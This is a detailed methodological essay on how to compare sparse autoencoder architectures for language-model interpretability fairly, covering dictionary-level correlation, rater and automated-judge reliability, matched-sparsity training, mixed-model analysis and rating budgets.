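There is good evidence that retraining changes which latents an SAE learns. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (van der Ben, Roch and colleagues, 2026) cites Paulo and Belrose, who found that SAEs trained on identical data learn different features when the random seed changes. In the Boltz-1 study of protein models, only 17 of the 141 sampled latents were stable across random starts.

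These results do not give a value for the ICC, because two dictionaries can contain different latents and still have the same share of interpretable ones. To measure the ICC, researchers would have to train several SAEs with the same settings and different seeds, then rate latents from each. The JumpReLU study had only one SAE for each combination of architecture and setting, so researchers cannot use its ratings to separate random variation between training runs from differences in how well an architecture suits each layer.

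The Gated study's most striking result, the advantage of 0.40 at MLP outputs, is still suggestive, but the dictionary effect also makes this evidence weaker than the published p-value implies. The 57 pairs of latents came from nine pairs of dictionaries, with five latent pairs from each of the five Pythia layers and eight from each of the four Gemma layers. The signed-rank test treated all 57 as independent. With an ICC of 0.1, the standard error would rise from 0.137 to about 0.171, and the one-sided p-value from 0.003 to about 0.01, or 0.03 after correcting for three sites. If the ICC were above about 0.16, the corrected p-value would exceed 0.05. These estimates use a normal approximation, which understates the p-values with so few dictionaries.

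### How far raters agree

Neither of the two main human studies had two people rate the same latent, so a difference between two raters' answers could have come from the latents or from the raters. The Gated study found some signs that its raters judged differently, but pairing the comparisons by rater largely removed this effect. Overall ratings did not differ detectably between the Pythia and Gemma latents (p = 0.84), so there was no sign that either panel was stricter, although a stricter panel could have gone undetected if its model's latents were easier to interpret.

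Random mistakes by raters make a real difference between architectures harder to detect. If raters reject 10% of each architecture's interpretable latents and accept 10% of the others, a true gap of 10 percentage points shrinks to 8. Detecting the smaller gap takes about 56% more ratings.

*From Input to Output* comes closest to measuring agreement between human raters. Its automated system agreed with one researcher on 38 of 40 latents and with the other on 37. Only two verdicts were possible, so the researchers could have disagreed with each other only on latents where exactly one of them disagreed with the system. There were at most five such latents, so the researchers agreed on at least 35 of the 40, or 88%. The rank correlations between the system's scores and the two researchers' ratings were 0.81 and 0.78.

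The two researchers judged the quality of an explanation that links the text on which a latent fires to the words it promotes, so their high agreement does not guarantee high agreement on Yes, Maybe or No ratings. Percentage agreement also depends on the share of latents that pass. If 90% pass, two people answering at random in that proportion would agree 82% of the time.

Other agreement figures, such as the 97.3% in *C²R* and the correlation of 0.83 in Paulo and Belrose's odd-one-out test, compare people with language models on prediction tasks. A correlation of 0.83 means the automated scores accounted for about 69% of the variance in the human ones. Both figures are encouraging for these tasks, but neither measures whether the remaining disagreement is spread equally across architectures.

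Language models can also disagree with one another. *From Input to Output* used a second model to re-judge explanations that the first had scored. The two models reached the same pass decision on 80.4% of the explanations that linked inputs to outputs and on 87.1% of those that covered outputs alone. These samples differed from the 40 latents that people rated, so the figures don't show that the first model agreed better with people than with another model.

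### What 154,000 automated scores add

In the JumpReLU paper, Rajamanoharan and colleagues used the language model Gemini Flash to score 1,000 latents from each of 154 SAEs. The model wrote an explanation of each latent from a set of passages, then predicted the latent's activations in the same passages, so an explanation could score well by describing accidental features of those passages. This applied to all three architectures, so it would distort the comparison only if it raised scores more for one architecture than for another.

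The average advantage of JumpReLU over Gated SAEs, which could partly reflect the pooling of different sparsity levels, was much smaller than the variation within each architecture. (The sentence that reports the ranking is incomplete, which leaves TopK's place in it unclear.)

These averages are less precise for comparing architectures than the number of latents suggests. Each architecture had about 51 dictionaries with 1,000 latents each, or roughly 51,000 scores. If the ICC is 0.1, the 1,000 latents from one dictionary count as about 10 independent latents, so the 51,000 scores count as about 510. The human study's 135 ratings count as 96. The automated study would then have about five times as much information about the architectures as the human study, from 380 times as many latents.

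Scoring more latents from the same dictionary soon adds little. The effective number of latents can never exceed 1/ICC, which is 10 in this example, and the first 50 latents give an effective number of 8.5. Training another SAE costs much more than scoring another thousand latents, so researchers can easily end up scoring more latents when another SAE would add more information.

### How high a score can be without learned structure

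Rajamanoharan and colleagues also scored an untrained JumpReLU SAE with random weights. Its latents scored much worse than trained ones but still had an average correlation clearly above zero.

A latent in an untrained SAE is a random direction with a threshold. Similar texts tend to have similar activation vectors, so the texts that activate the latent most strongly may share a topic or a few words. A language model can describe that pattern and predict some of the activations. An untrained SAE can therefore score above zero, which is the expected score of a judge who guesses.

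Subtracting a random baseline changes how large the difference between two SAEs seems. Suppose two trained SAEs score 0.40 and 0.36, and a random one scores 0.30. The first trained SAE scores 11% higher than the second, but its gain over the random SAE is two thirds larger (0.10 against 0.06). Klotz and colleagues made this kind of correction in their study of image models.

*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* showed in tests on artificial data that an SAE can reconstruct activations well without finding the right concepts.

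Neither of the main human studies included latents from an untrained SAE, so nobody knows how often their raters would have answered Yes for such latents. This matters because a rater can sometimes write an explanation from just a few passages that share a topic.

### How the scoring pipeline changes the scores

An automated score depends on the text collection, the passages drawn from it, the language model that writes the explanation, and the wording. Van der Ben and colleagues varied these choices one at a time and measured how much the scores changed. They used SAEs for two language models, Pythia-160M and Apertus-8B, and calculated four scores:

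- **Simulation**: a language model predicts how strongly the latent fires, and the score is the correlation with the real activations.
- **Detection**: a language model picks out the passages on which the latent fires from a mixture that includes random ones.
- **Fuzzing**: a language model judges whether the marked tokens in a passage fit the explanation.
- **Purity**: a language model rates how clearly each passage expresses the explanation, and the score is high if the latent fires most strongly on the passages that express it clearly.

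For the pipeline experiments, they used one BatchTopK SAE per language model. They compared four text collections (two of general web text, one of Wikipedia articles and one of code) and five random draws of ten passages from the 100 that activated each latent most strongly. They also compared two explainer models, Gemini Flash and GPT-4o-mini, and three paraphrases of each explanation with the original. In a final experiment, they held all these choices fixed and compared BatchTopK, Matryoshka and ReLU SAEs. Each condition covered between 100 and 267 latents, and they used Gemini Flash for all the scoring.

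The table shows the percentage of the variance they attributed to each source, first for Pythia and then for Apertus.

| Score | Text collection | Draw of passages | Explainer | Wording | Architecture |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation | 38 / 39 | 50 / 47 | 5 / 5 | 4 / 5 | 2 / 3 |
| Detection | 60 / 46 | 20 / 17 | 11 / 9 | 8 / 13 | 1 / 15 |
| Fuzzing | 48 / 29 | 11 / 8 | 11 / 6 | 29 / 57 | 0 / 0 |
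| Purity | 24 / 23 | 63 / 62 | 7 / 9 | 7 / 5 | 0 / 1 |

The four pipeline choices together account for more of the variance than architecture in every row. The paper's main text gives slightly different values for a few entries, such as 59% instead of 50% for the effect of draws on simulation scores for Pythia. The percentages in each row add up to about 100 without including differences between latents, so they seem to be shares of the variance from these five sources, not of the total variance in the scores.

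The figures for architecture are the least certain. They come from only three SAEs per language model, one for each architecture. With a variance estimated from three values, the true variance could be from about a quarter of the estimate to 40 times as large, under the usual assumptions. The published intervals are much narrower, probably because they reflect uncertainty about latents and not about architectures. The Apertus SAEs also differed greatly in sparsity. According to the reported sparsity, the ReLU SAE had about 4,080 active latents per token, compared with about 160 in each of the other two.

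The large effect of random draws has an odd pattern. The table gives the average score in each of the five draws.

| Draw | Simulation, Pythia | Simulation, Apertus | Purity, Pythia | Purity, Apertus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.21 | 0.15 | 0.55 | 0.56 |
| Second | 0.27 | 0.21 | 0.62 | 0.61 |
| Third | 0.52 | 0.46 | 0.49 | 0.46 |
| Fourth | 0.08 | 0.09 | 0.39 | 0.40 |
| Fifth | −0.12 | −0.13 | 0.30 | 0.28 |

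If each latent had its own independent draw, chance differences would largely cancel out over the 239 Pythia latents, and the average simulation score would typically move by about 0.02. Instead, it moved by as much as 0.65, and it rose and fell in the same order for two language models whose SAEs have no latents in common. Each draw must therefore have affected all the latents at once. The same random seed may have picked the same positions from every latent's ranked list of 100 passages, so that some draws contained stronger activations than others for every latent. If so, much of the variance from draws would disappear in a comparison that used the same draw for both architectures.

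Van der Ben and colleagues also calculated how reliable the scores of individual latents were. They again used an intraclass correlation, but here each group is one latent scored under several conditions. A high value is good because it means the score depends mostly on the latent. They treat values below 0.5 as poor and values of at least 0.75 as good. The first figure is again for Pythia and the second for Apertus.

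| What varied | Simulation | Detection | Fuzzing | Purity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text collection | 0.03 / 0.16 | 0.15 / 0.41 | 0.08 / 0.02 | 0.12 / 0.11 |
| Draw of passages | −0.02 / −0.05 | 0.18 / 0.07 | 0.35 / 0.16 | −0.01 / −0.08 |
| Explainer | 0.57 / 0.44 | 0.75 / 0.85 | 0.30 / 0.13 | 0.48 / 0.29 |
| Wording | 0.86 / 0.93 | 0.82 / 0.93 | 0.24 / 0.27 | 0.65 / 0.85 |

Rewording an explanation barely changed the simulation and detection scores, but changing the text collection or the passages changed them a lot. Variation between collections is not always a fault, since a latent for legal language may have little to respond to in a collection of code. However, scores were also unstable between the two collections of general web text, where specialisation is a less likely explanation.

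This version of the ICC counts a shift in every latent's score as unreliability, which lowers the values for draws. Such a shift cannot explain all of the instability, because it would leave the ranking of latents unchanged, yet the ten latents with the highest simulation scores in one draw overlapped with the top ten in another about as much as chance would predict. One Pythia latent received nearly the same explanation in all five draws, about algebraic equations, but its simulation score ranged from −0.18 to 0.73.

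A score that is unreliable for single latents can still have a stable average. Detection had an ICC of only 0.18 and 0.07 between draws, but its average stayed between 0.61 and 0.63 for Pythia and close to 0.60 for Apertus. Errors on individual latents mostly cancel out when averaged over a few hundred latents. Detection scores are therefore a poor way to find the ten clearest latents in an SAE, but may be good enough to compare the averages of two SAEs.

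The architecture experiment shows how easily a pipeline effect can be mistaken for an architectural one. On Apertus, the BatchTopK SAE had an average detection score of 0.70, against 0.62 for the Matryoshka SAE. That gap is about 0.7 standard deviations, based on the published averages and standard deviations, although the main text describes all the Apertus differences as small. But the same BatchTopK SAE scored 0.62 in the experiment on explainers, with the same text collection and explainer, so its score varied between experiments as much as the scores of the two architectures differed. This may be because different latents qualified for each experiment. Of the 244 Apertus latents that fired at least once in the main text collection, only 130 had the full ten passages.

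Which architecture came out ahead also depended on the score used. On Pythia, the ReLU SAE beat the Matryoshka SAE on simulation by 0.76 to 0.60, but the Matryoshka SAE was slightly ahead on detection and the two were level on fuzzing.

### When judge error cancels

Errors that raise or lower both architectures' scores equally do not affect the difference between them. An easy text collection or a generous explainer is harmless if researchers use it for both SAEs. These errors do not cancel between papers with different pipelines, which is why van der Ben and colleagues direct their warning at comparisons across papers.

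Errors on individual latents shrink the difference even when the judge treats both architectures alike. Let $s$ be the probability that a judge passes an interpretable latent and $f$ the probability that it passes an uninterpretable one. If $p$ is the true share of interpretable latents, the observed share is

$$q=s\,p+f\,(1-p)$$

If $s$ and $f$ are the same for both architectures, the observed difference is $(s-f)$ times the true one. Suppose 70% of A's latents and 60% of B's are interpretable, and the judge passes 90% of interpretable latents ($s = 0.9$) and 30% of the others ($f = 0.3$). A then scores 72% and B scores 66%. A is still ahead, but the observed gap is 6 points instead of 10, so researchers need almost three times as many latents to detect it.

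The comparison can rank the architectures in the wrong order if the judge's error rates depend on the architecture. For instance, many of B's uninterpretable latents might fire on single words, which makes their examples look consistent. If the judge passes 60% of B's uninterpretable latents and still only 30% of A's, B scores 78% against A's 72%, reversing their true order. Scoring more latents would only make the wrong ranking look more certain.

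A judge can agree closely with people overall and still make more errors on one kind of SAE than on another, because overall agreement averages the errors over all the SAEs. The check in *C²R* probably covered only 15 latents from each of its two kinds of SAE. If the judge were wrong about 10% of the latents from one kind and 20% from the other, it would make about one or two errors on the first and three on the second, a difference too small to notice.

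The pipeline experiments also don't show how often a different text collection or explainer would change which architecture comes out ahead. Van der Ben and colleagues compared architectures with one text collection and one explainer, and their statistical model adds the effects of architecture and pipeline without allowing them to interact.

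## How to build a comparison at matched settings

No way of matching two architectures is neutral. SAEs with the same L0 usually differ in fidelity, and SAEs of the same width can differ in how much compute they take to train. Researchers therefore have to decide what they want to know before training, because that determines which settings they should hold equal.

### Choosing the question

| Held equal | What a difference in ratings would mean | Who would want to know |
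|---|---|---|
| L0, width and training tokens | One architecture produces clearer latents when the same number fire | Researchers who design encoders, and people who can read only so many latents per token |
| Fidelity, width and training tokens | One architecture has clearer latents for the same damage to the language model's predictions | Someone who needs an SAE to preserve a given amount of the model's behaviour |
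| Training compute | One architecture has clearer latents for the same money | A team with a fixed computing budget |
| Tuning effort, with each architecture at its own best setting | The best version of one architecture is clearer than the best version of the other | Someone choosing which SAE to download or publish |

Two architectures can tie on one of these questions and differ on another, as the end-to-end and local SAEs did at equal L0 and equal fidelity.

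Comparing each architecture at its best setting requires defining "best" by more than interpretability ratings. These ratings tend to rise as L0 falls, so choosing by them alone would often select the sparsest SAE available, even if its latents blend several concepts. Researchers could instead set a minimum fidelity or choose the L0 at which sparse probing performs best, which was near 200 in the language models that Chanin and Garriga-Alonso tested.

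Choosing an SAE by its ratings also exaggerates its quality. Suppose an architecture has six SAEs at different sparsity levels, people would answer Yes to 60% of the latents in each, and raters judge 45 latents per SAE. The highest observed share would average about 69%. With twelve SAEs it would average about 72%, so an architecture would look better just because it had more candidates. A fresh set of ratings for the chosen SAE removes this bias.

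### One point or a whole curve

Researchers can rate latents from several SAEs of each architecture, covering a range of L0 values, and plot the share of Yes answers against L0. The plot would show whether one architecture has clearer latents at low L0 and the other at high L0, which a comparison at a single L0 would miss. Researchers can also plot the same ratings against fidelity, and so use one set of SAEs to answer the first two questions in the table.

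The drawback is that testing each L0 level separately takes more ratings. Detecting a 10-point difference takes about 380 independent ratings per architecture at one level, so detecting it at each of four levels takes about 1,520 per architecture.

Detecting a change in the difference takes just as many ratings. Suppose one architecture is 5 points ahead in the sparser half of the range and 5 points behind in the denser half, a change of 10 points. Each half has only half of the ratings, and the calculation subtracts one uncertain difference from another. The standard error is therefore twice that of the average difference, so the study again needs four times as many ratings as it would to detect a 10-point average difference. A reasonable compromise is to choose a sample size for the average difference and use the curve only to look for large reversals. With 380 ratings per architecture,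 the study could reliably detect a 20-point change between the two halves.

### Training the SAEs

For a comparison at equal L0, every SAE should have the same width and train on the same activations for the same number of tokens. Training should continue until the loss has levelled off for both architectures. In the Gated study, Rajamanoharan and colleagues found that their loss curves levelled off after just over a billion tokens. Interpretability may take longer than loss to level off, so researchers should check it separately.

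Tuning is harder to equalise because the same settings do not suit every architecture equally. The Gated study used a learning rate of 0.001 for baseline SAEs and 0.0003 for Gated ones, partly because the two implementations scaled the reconstruction error differently. Using one value for both might have put one of them at a disadvantage, even though it would have looked fairer. In the JumpReLU study, Rajamanoharan and colleagues used the same learning rate and batch size for all three architectures. They had found in early experiments that setting the optimiser's momentum low slightly improved JumpReLU SAEs, and they used low momentum for every architecture.

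It is better to tune each architecture with equal effort than to give them all the same settings. Researchers could give each architecture the same number of trial runs, search a similarly wide range of settings, and choose between runs by the same measure, such as reconstruction error at a given L0. They should finish tuning before anyone rates a latent.

The next step is to train each architecture at several L0 values, such as 25, 50, 100 and 200. In TopK and BatchTopK SAEs, the experimenter sets $K$ to the target. For JumpReLU SAEs, Rajamanoharan and colleagues replace the usual sparsity penalty with one that grows as L0 moves away from a target $T$:

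$$\mathcal{L}(x)=\lVert x-\hat{x}\rVert_2^2+\lambda\left(\frac{\lVert f(x)\rVert_0}{T}-1\right)^2$$

Here $\lVert f(x)\rVert_0$ is the number of latents active on the token. If the target is 50, a token with 60 active latents is 20% over and adds $0.04\lambda$ to the loss. With $\lambda=1$, the SAEs the researchers trained on layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B ended up close to their targets and reconstructed activations about as well as ordinary JumpReLU SAEs. *Resurrecting the Salmon* (2025) used this kind of penalty to train SAEs on medical text.

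As written, the formula also penalises variation between tokens. If $N$ is the number of active latents on a token and $\bar{N}$ is its average, the average penalty is

$$\lambda\left[\left(\frac{\bar{N}}{T}-1\right)^2+\frac{\operatorname{Var}(N)}{T^2}\right]$$

Suppose half of the tokens activate 10 latents and half activate 90. The average L0 is 50, but a penalty computed separately for each token still averages $0.64\lambda$. Training would push the SAE towards using 50 latents on every token, as TopK does, and remove some of the flexibility that distinguishes JumpReLU. Applying the penalty to the average L0 of a large batch largely avoids this. Researchers should state which version they used, because the loss is part of the architecture.

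Setting a target L0 also overrides JumpReLU's apparent tendency to settle near a suitable L0, which Chanin and Garriga-Alonso saw on artificial data. This is acceptable when comparing architectures at equal L0, but a comparison of each architecture at its best should account for it.

For ReLU and Gated SAEs, researchers have to search for the penalty coefficient that gives the target L0. Restarting dead latents during training makes the search harder, because each restart tended to raise L0 in the Gated study by Rajamanoharan and colleagues. In *SynthSAEBench*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso instead trained ReLU and JumpReLU SAEs with a controller that adjusts the coefficient during training until L0 reaches the target.

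If no SAE has the target L0, researchers can interpolate between the two nearest ones. Suppose the target is 75, and people answer Yes to 68% of latents at an L0 of 60 and to 60% at an L0 of 90. On a logarithmic scale, 75 is 55% of the way from 60 to 90, so the estimate is 68 − 0.55 × 8, or about 64%. With equal numbers of ratings from both SAEs, this estimate is about as precise as if all the ratings had come from one SAE at the target. Extrapolating beyond the trained range is much riskier.

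SAEs that are closely matched in L0 and fidelity can still differ in how many of their latents are live. *Rational Sparse Autoencoder* (2026) compares a new design with the JumpReLU SAEs it starts from, after adjusting its L0 to within 1% of theirs. For SAEs with 4,096 latents on Gemma-2-2B, both designs had an L0 of 38 and the same squared error, and the rise in prediction loss differed by 0.001. But 97% of the new SAE's latents fired on the evaluation text, compared with 76% of the JumpReLU SAE's. A study that sampled only live latents would therefore have about 3,970 to choose from in the new SAE and 3,110 in the JumpReLU SAE.

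Researchers need several training runs with different random seeds for each architecture and setting. Repeated runs show how much the results vary by chance and whether a rated latent reappears. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026) warns that a latent may look interpretable without being reproducible, because automated methods can produce plausible explanations even for random directions.

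### Collecting the ratings

Raters should see latents in random order, without knowing their architecture, L0 or seed. Each rater should rate the same number of latents from every architecture at every L0. If two raters rate some of the same latents, researchers can measure how much they agree.

Researchers should choose whether to draw latents uniformly, in proportion to activation frequency, or within frequency bands based on the question they are studying. They should write down this rule before sampling and record how many latents they excluded from each SAE.

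A third group of latents, from an SAE that ought to do worse, would test whether the ratings can detect a difference. Drug trials that compare two active treatments sometimes include a placebo for the same reason. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* describes suitable SAEs, whose latent directions or activation patterns are constrained to random values. These scored 0.87 on interpretability, compared with 0.90 for fully trained SAEs. If human raters also rated them nearly the same as fully trained SAEs, finding two trained architectures equivalent within 10 points would mean little, because a partly random SAE could pass the same test.

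### Analysing the ratings

A mixed model can estimate the effect of the architecture while allowing for ratings that come in groups. It combines fixed effects, which are the differences researchers want to estimate, with random effects, which describe how much groups such as dictionaries vary around them. For two architectures, a simple version is

$$y=\mu+\alpha A+\beta s+\gamma A s+r_{\text{rater}}+d_{\text{dictionary}}+\varepsilon$$

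Here $y$ is 1 for a Yes and 0 otherwise, $A$ is 1 for the new architecture and 0 for the old one, and $s=\log_2(L_0/50)$ counts how many times L0 has doubled from 50. The terms have the following meanings:

- $\alpha$ is the difference between the architectures at an L0 of 50.
- $\beta$ is the change in the old architecture's share of Yes answers each time L0 doubles.
- $\gamma$, the interaction, is the change in the difference between the architectures each time L0 doubles.
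- $r$ allows some raters to be stricter than others, and $d$ allows some dictionaries to be clearer than others of the same architecture and L0.

Suppose $\alpha$ is 2 points and $\gamma$ is −4 points. The new architecture is then 6 points ahead at an L0 of 25 and 2 ahead at 50, but 2 behind at 100 and 6 behind at 200. The average difference over these four levels is zero, so an analysis without the interaction would miss the reversal.

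Researchers can account for ratings that share a dictionary more simply by averaging the ratings within each dictionary and comparing the averages. This gives much the same result if every dictionary has the same number of ratings. With only about five raters, it is safer to estimate a separate fixed effect for each person, because that is too few people to show how much raters vary in general. A logistic or ordinal model suits Yes, Maybe and No answers better than this linear one, but researchers then have to convert its results back into percentage points.

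Activation frequency and fidelity are outcomes of training, so this model should exclude them if the aim is to measure the full effect of the architecture at a given L0. Researchers can compare architectures at equal fidelity by replacing $s$ with the measured rise in prediction loss, provided they state that this estimates a different effect.

### A published grid of 90 SAEs

In *Does Higher Interpretability Imply Better Utility?*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026) followed much of this procedure. They trained 90 SAEs, one for each combination of three language models (Gemma-2-2B, Qwen-2.5-3B and Gemma-2-9B), five architectures (ReLU, Gated, TopK, BatchTopK and JumpReLU) and six L0 levels from about 50 to 820. Every SAE had 16,384 latents and was trained on about 500 million tokens from the same text collection.

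They mainly asked whether SAEs with more interpretable latents are also better for steering, which means adding a latent's direction to the language model's activations to push its output towards a concept. A language model scored both interpretability and steering. The researchers then used Kendall's $\tau$ to measure how often the more interpretable of two SAEs was also better for steering. Kendall's $\tau$ is 1 if the rankings by interpretability and steering always agree, 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if they always disagree.

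Across all 90 SAEs, $\tau$ was 0.30, a fairly weak association. It was 0.54 among SAEs with an L0 of about 50 and −0.22 among those with an L0 of about 520, although the estimates for single sparsity levels are imprecise. A study at only one L0 could therefore have found a clear association or none, depending on the L0 used.

In Wang and colleagues' analysis, each architecture's group contains 18 SAEs, from all three language models and all six sparsity levels. Each group therefore fixes one factor and lets the other two vary, although they describe the analysis as varying one factor at a time. To vary only the architecture, they would have needed 18 groups of five SAEs, with the same language model and L0 within each group. Their grid contains these groups, so a reanalysis could make this comparison.

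| Equal across architectures | Not equal, or not shown to be equal |
|---|---|
| Width | Measured L0, especially for ReLU and Gated SAEs |
| Text and number of tokens | Training compute |
| Language model and layer | Progress towards convergence |
| Learning rate and batch size | How well the shared settings suit each architecture |
| Scoring method and number of latents scored | Number of live latents and their activation frequencies |

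L0 is the setting least certain to match. The researchers set it directly for TopK and BatchTopK and used a target for JumpReLU, but they trained ReLU and Gated SAEs with six penalty coefficients each, meant to span the same range. The paper describes its comparison as at "matched sparsity ranks", so the third-sparsest ReLU SAE may be grouped with the third-sparsest TopK SAE even if their L0 values differ. The same risk applies to the 252 public SAEs that accompany *SAEBench*. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026) explains that their labels run from 0 for the sparsest SAE in each set to 5 for the least sparse, so SAEs with the same label need not have the same L0.

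The training budget of about 500 million tokens could also affect the comparison. The Gated study's loss curves flattened at a billion tokens, although the two studies used different language models and settings. In *SAEBench*, TopK SAEs needed fewer tokens than ReLU SAEs to reach a given interpretability score, so stopping early may favour TopK.

The scoring task changes with L0. A language model reads a description of a latent and predicts which of 14 short passages activate it. Four passages come from places where the latent fires, and the other ten are random. At an L0 of 50, the average latent fires on 0.3% of tokens, so a random passage of 21 tokens has about a 6% chance of activating it. At an L0 of 820, the chance is about 66%. A judge that always answered "none" would then score about 67% at the lower L0 and 24% at the higher one. These passage chances and judge scores assume that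 a latent's activations are spread evenly through the text. Comparing architectures at unequal L0 would therefore confound differences between the SAEs with differences in test difficulty.

Like the JumpReLU study, the grid has only one SAE per combination, so it can't separate random variation between training runs from how well an architecture suits a particular language model.

### Comparing dictionaries with the same encoder

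The comparisons so far evaluate an encoder and a decoder together. In an appendix to the Gated paper, Rajamanoharan and colleagues separate them. They keep the decoder, which contains the latents' directions, and replace the encoder with an algorithm that searches for the best combination of latents for each activation vector. Leaving out the constant term, the algorithm looks for activations $a$ that minimise

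$$\lVert x-W_{\text{dec}}\,a\rVert_2^2$$

with at most $K$ active latents and no negative activations. Finding the exact answer would take far too long for a dictionary with hundreds of thousands of latents, so the researchers use a method called gradient pursuit. It starts with no latents and repeatedly adds the one whose direction best matches the part of $x$ still missing from the reconstruction. After each addition, it adjusts the strengths of all the latents chosen so far.

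Because $K$ is now a setting of the algorithm, any dictionary can run at any L0 without retraining. This matches sparsity exactly, even between SAEs trained at very different L0 values.

At most sparsity levels, the Gated dictionaries recovered slightly more of the language model's loss than the baseline ones. The advantage of Gated SAEs therefore comes partly from better directions, though the gap between the best dictionaries of each kind was marginal. Surprisingly, dictionaries trained at a high L0 often did better at a low L0 than dictionaries trained at that low L0. With ten latents per token, a dictionary from an SAE with an L0 of about 100 beat one trained at an L0 of about 10. This fits the evidence that training at too low an L0 blends concepts together. Another suggested reason is that faint activations inflate the L0 of baseline SAEs.

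This method compares how well dictionaries reconstruct activations, not how well people understand their latents. Raters judge a latent by the passages it fires on, and changing the encoder changes those passages. Suppose a dictionary has perpendicular latents for "French" and "poetry" and a third latent for "French poetry" that points halfway between them. On a French poem, where both concepts have a strength of 1, the third latent matches best and reconstructs the activation on its own. The search then stops, so a rater would see that the French latent doesn't fire on French poems, even though a linear encoder with the same directions could activate it on them.

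Using search to find a language model's concepts also faces a theoretical objection. Bricken and colleagues argue that a language model is unlikely to use features that only an iterative search can recover, because its own layers could not easily extract them. Rajamanoharan and colleagues cite this argument but regard the question as open.

Researchers could still use encoder replacement to help explain a difference in ratings, by collecting ratings for each dictionary once with its own encoder and once with the shared algorithm. If one architecture were ahead only with its own encoder, the encoder would be the likely cause, whereas a lead in both sets of ratings would probably come from the dictionary's directions.

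### A worked rating budget

Suppose researchers want to show that two architectures are equivalent within 10 points. With 60% Yes answers and a true difference of zero, the equivalence test needs about 411 independent ratings per architecture for 80% power. Suppose also that the intraclass correlation for dictionaries is 0.05, an illustrative value. With $D$ dictionaries per architecture and $m$ rated latents from each, the design effect gives the requirement

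$$\frac{Dm}{1+0.05\,(m-1)}\geq 411$$

As $m$ grows, the left side approaches $D/0.05$, or 20 independent ratings per dictionary. Twelve dictionaries therefore provide at most 240 independent ratings, however many latents people rate. The comparison needs at least 21 dictionaries, and even with 21, people would have to rate an impractical number of latents.

| Dictionaries per architecture | Latents rated from each | Ratings per architecture |
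|---|---|---|
| 12 | No number is enough | – |
| 25 | 88 | 2,200 |
| 30 | 42 | 1,260 |
| 40 | 21 | 840 |
| 60 | 10 | 600 |
| 100 | 5 | 500 |

Forty dictionaries per architecture, with 21 latents rated in each, are a reasonable compromise. The design effect is 2, so the 840 ratings are equivalent to 420 independent ones. The dictionaries could come from ten seeds at each of four L0 levels, which would also show how ratings change with L0. Comparing two architectures would take 80 SAEs and 1,680 ratings. Five raters would each judge 336 latents, about four times as many per rater as in the JumpReLU study.

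This budget is enough to estimate the average difference across the four sparsity levels, but not how the difference changes with sparsity. The 95% interval for the change in the difference from the two sparser levels to the two denser ones would be about ±13 points.

The compute needed for training depends heavily on the size of the SAEs. Wang and colleagues trained their 30 SAEs for Gemma-2-2B in about 17 hours on two GPUs, so 80 similar ones would take about 45 hours. The SAEs in the JumpReLU study had eight times as many latents and trained on 16 times as many tokens, so each would need roughly 128 times as much compute for activation vectors of the same length. Training many SAEs is more practical when they are small, but the results may not hold for wider ones.

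The budget also depends on the assumed intraclass correlation and the assumed difference between architectures. With a correlation of 0.01, 12 dictionaries with 52 latents each would be enough. With a correlation of 0.1, even 40 dictionaries would be slightly too few. If the architectures truly differed by 5 points, the test would need about 1,190 independent ratings per architecture, which would require at least 60 dictionaries at a correlation of 0.05. Researchers could roughly estimate the correlation from automated scores for a few seeds before recruiting raters, although human ratings may vary between dictionaries by a different amount.

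### Reducing the number of human ratings

Raters can compare latents in pairs matched on language model, layer, site and L0. This slightly reduces the number of latents needed per dictionary, from 21 to 19 if ratings within a pair have a correlation of 0.1 after accounting for differences between dictionaries.

Combining human and automated ratings could save much more. Suppose people rate a random sample of $n$ latents and a language model scores those and many others, $N$ in total. The combined estimate of the share of Yes answers is

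$$\hat{p}=\bar{y}_n+b\,(\bar{s}_N-\bar{s}_n)$$

Here $\bar{y}_n$ is the share of Yes answers in the human sample, $\bar{s}_n$ and $\bar{s}_N$ are the average automated scores for the sample and for all $N$ latents, and $b$ is the change in the share of Yes answers associated with a one-unit rise in the automated score. Suppose people answer Yes for 60% of the sample, and the automated scores average 0.70 for the sample and 0.72 for all the latents. The sampled latents then seem slightly less interpretable than average. If $b$ is 0.8, the estimate becomes 0.60 + 0.8 × (0.72 − 0.70) = 0.616, or 61.6%.

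A judge that scores too high does not bias this estimate, because the excess raises both automated averages equally. Researchers need human ratings from both architectures and should correct each one's score separately, because a judge that overrates one architecture more than the other could otherwise distort the comparison.

If $r$ is the correlation between human and automated ratings of latents within a dictionary, a large automated sample multiplies the variance due to the choice of latents by $1-r^2$. With 40 dictionaries per architecture, an $r$ of 0.5 would reduce the human ratings needed per dictionary from 21 to 16, or 640 per architecture. An $r$ of 0.83 would reduce them to seven, or 280 per architecture. Paulo and Belrose found a correlation of 0.83 when people and a language model did the same odd-one-out test, so the correlation with Yes, Maybe or No ratings may be lower. Neither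 method removes the need for enough dictionaries.

### What a paper should report

Readers can judge whether a comparison was fair if the paper includes the following:

- **The question.** What the researchers held equal and why, with the equivalence margin and sample size they chose before collecting ratings.
- **Every rated SAE.** Its measured L0, width, training tokens, compute, squared error and rise in prediction loss, with the share of dead latents and the threshold that defines them.
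- **Tuning.** How many runs each architecture had, which settings the researchers varied, and how they chose the final SAEs.
- **Repeats.** The number of seeds per setting and how much the ratings varied between them.
- **Sampling.** The rule for drawing latents, the text used to find examples, the number of exclusions per architecture, and each rated latent's activation frequency.
- **Raters.** Who they were, what they saw, the exact question they answered, and how often they agreed.
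- **Results.** The difference between architectures with its interval, overall and at each L0, and the individual ratings labelled by latent, dictionary and rater.
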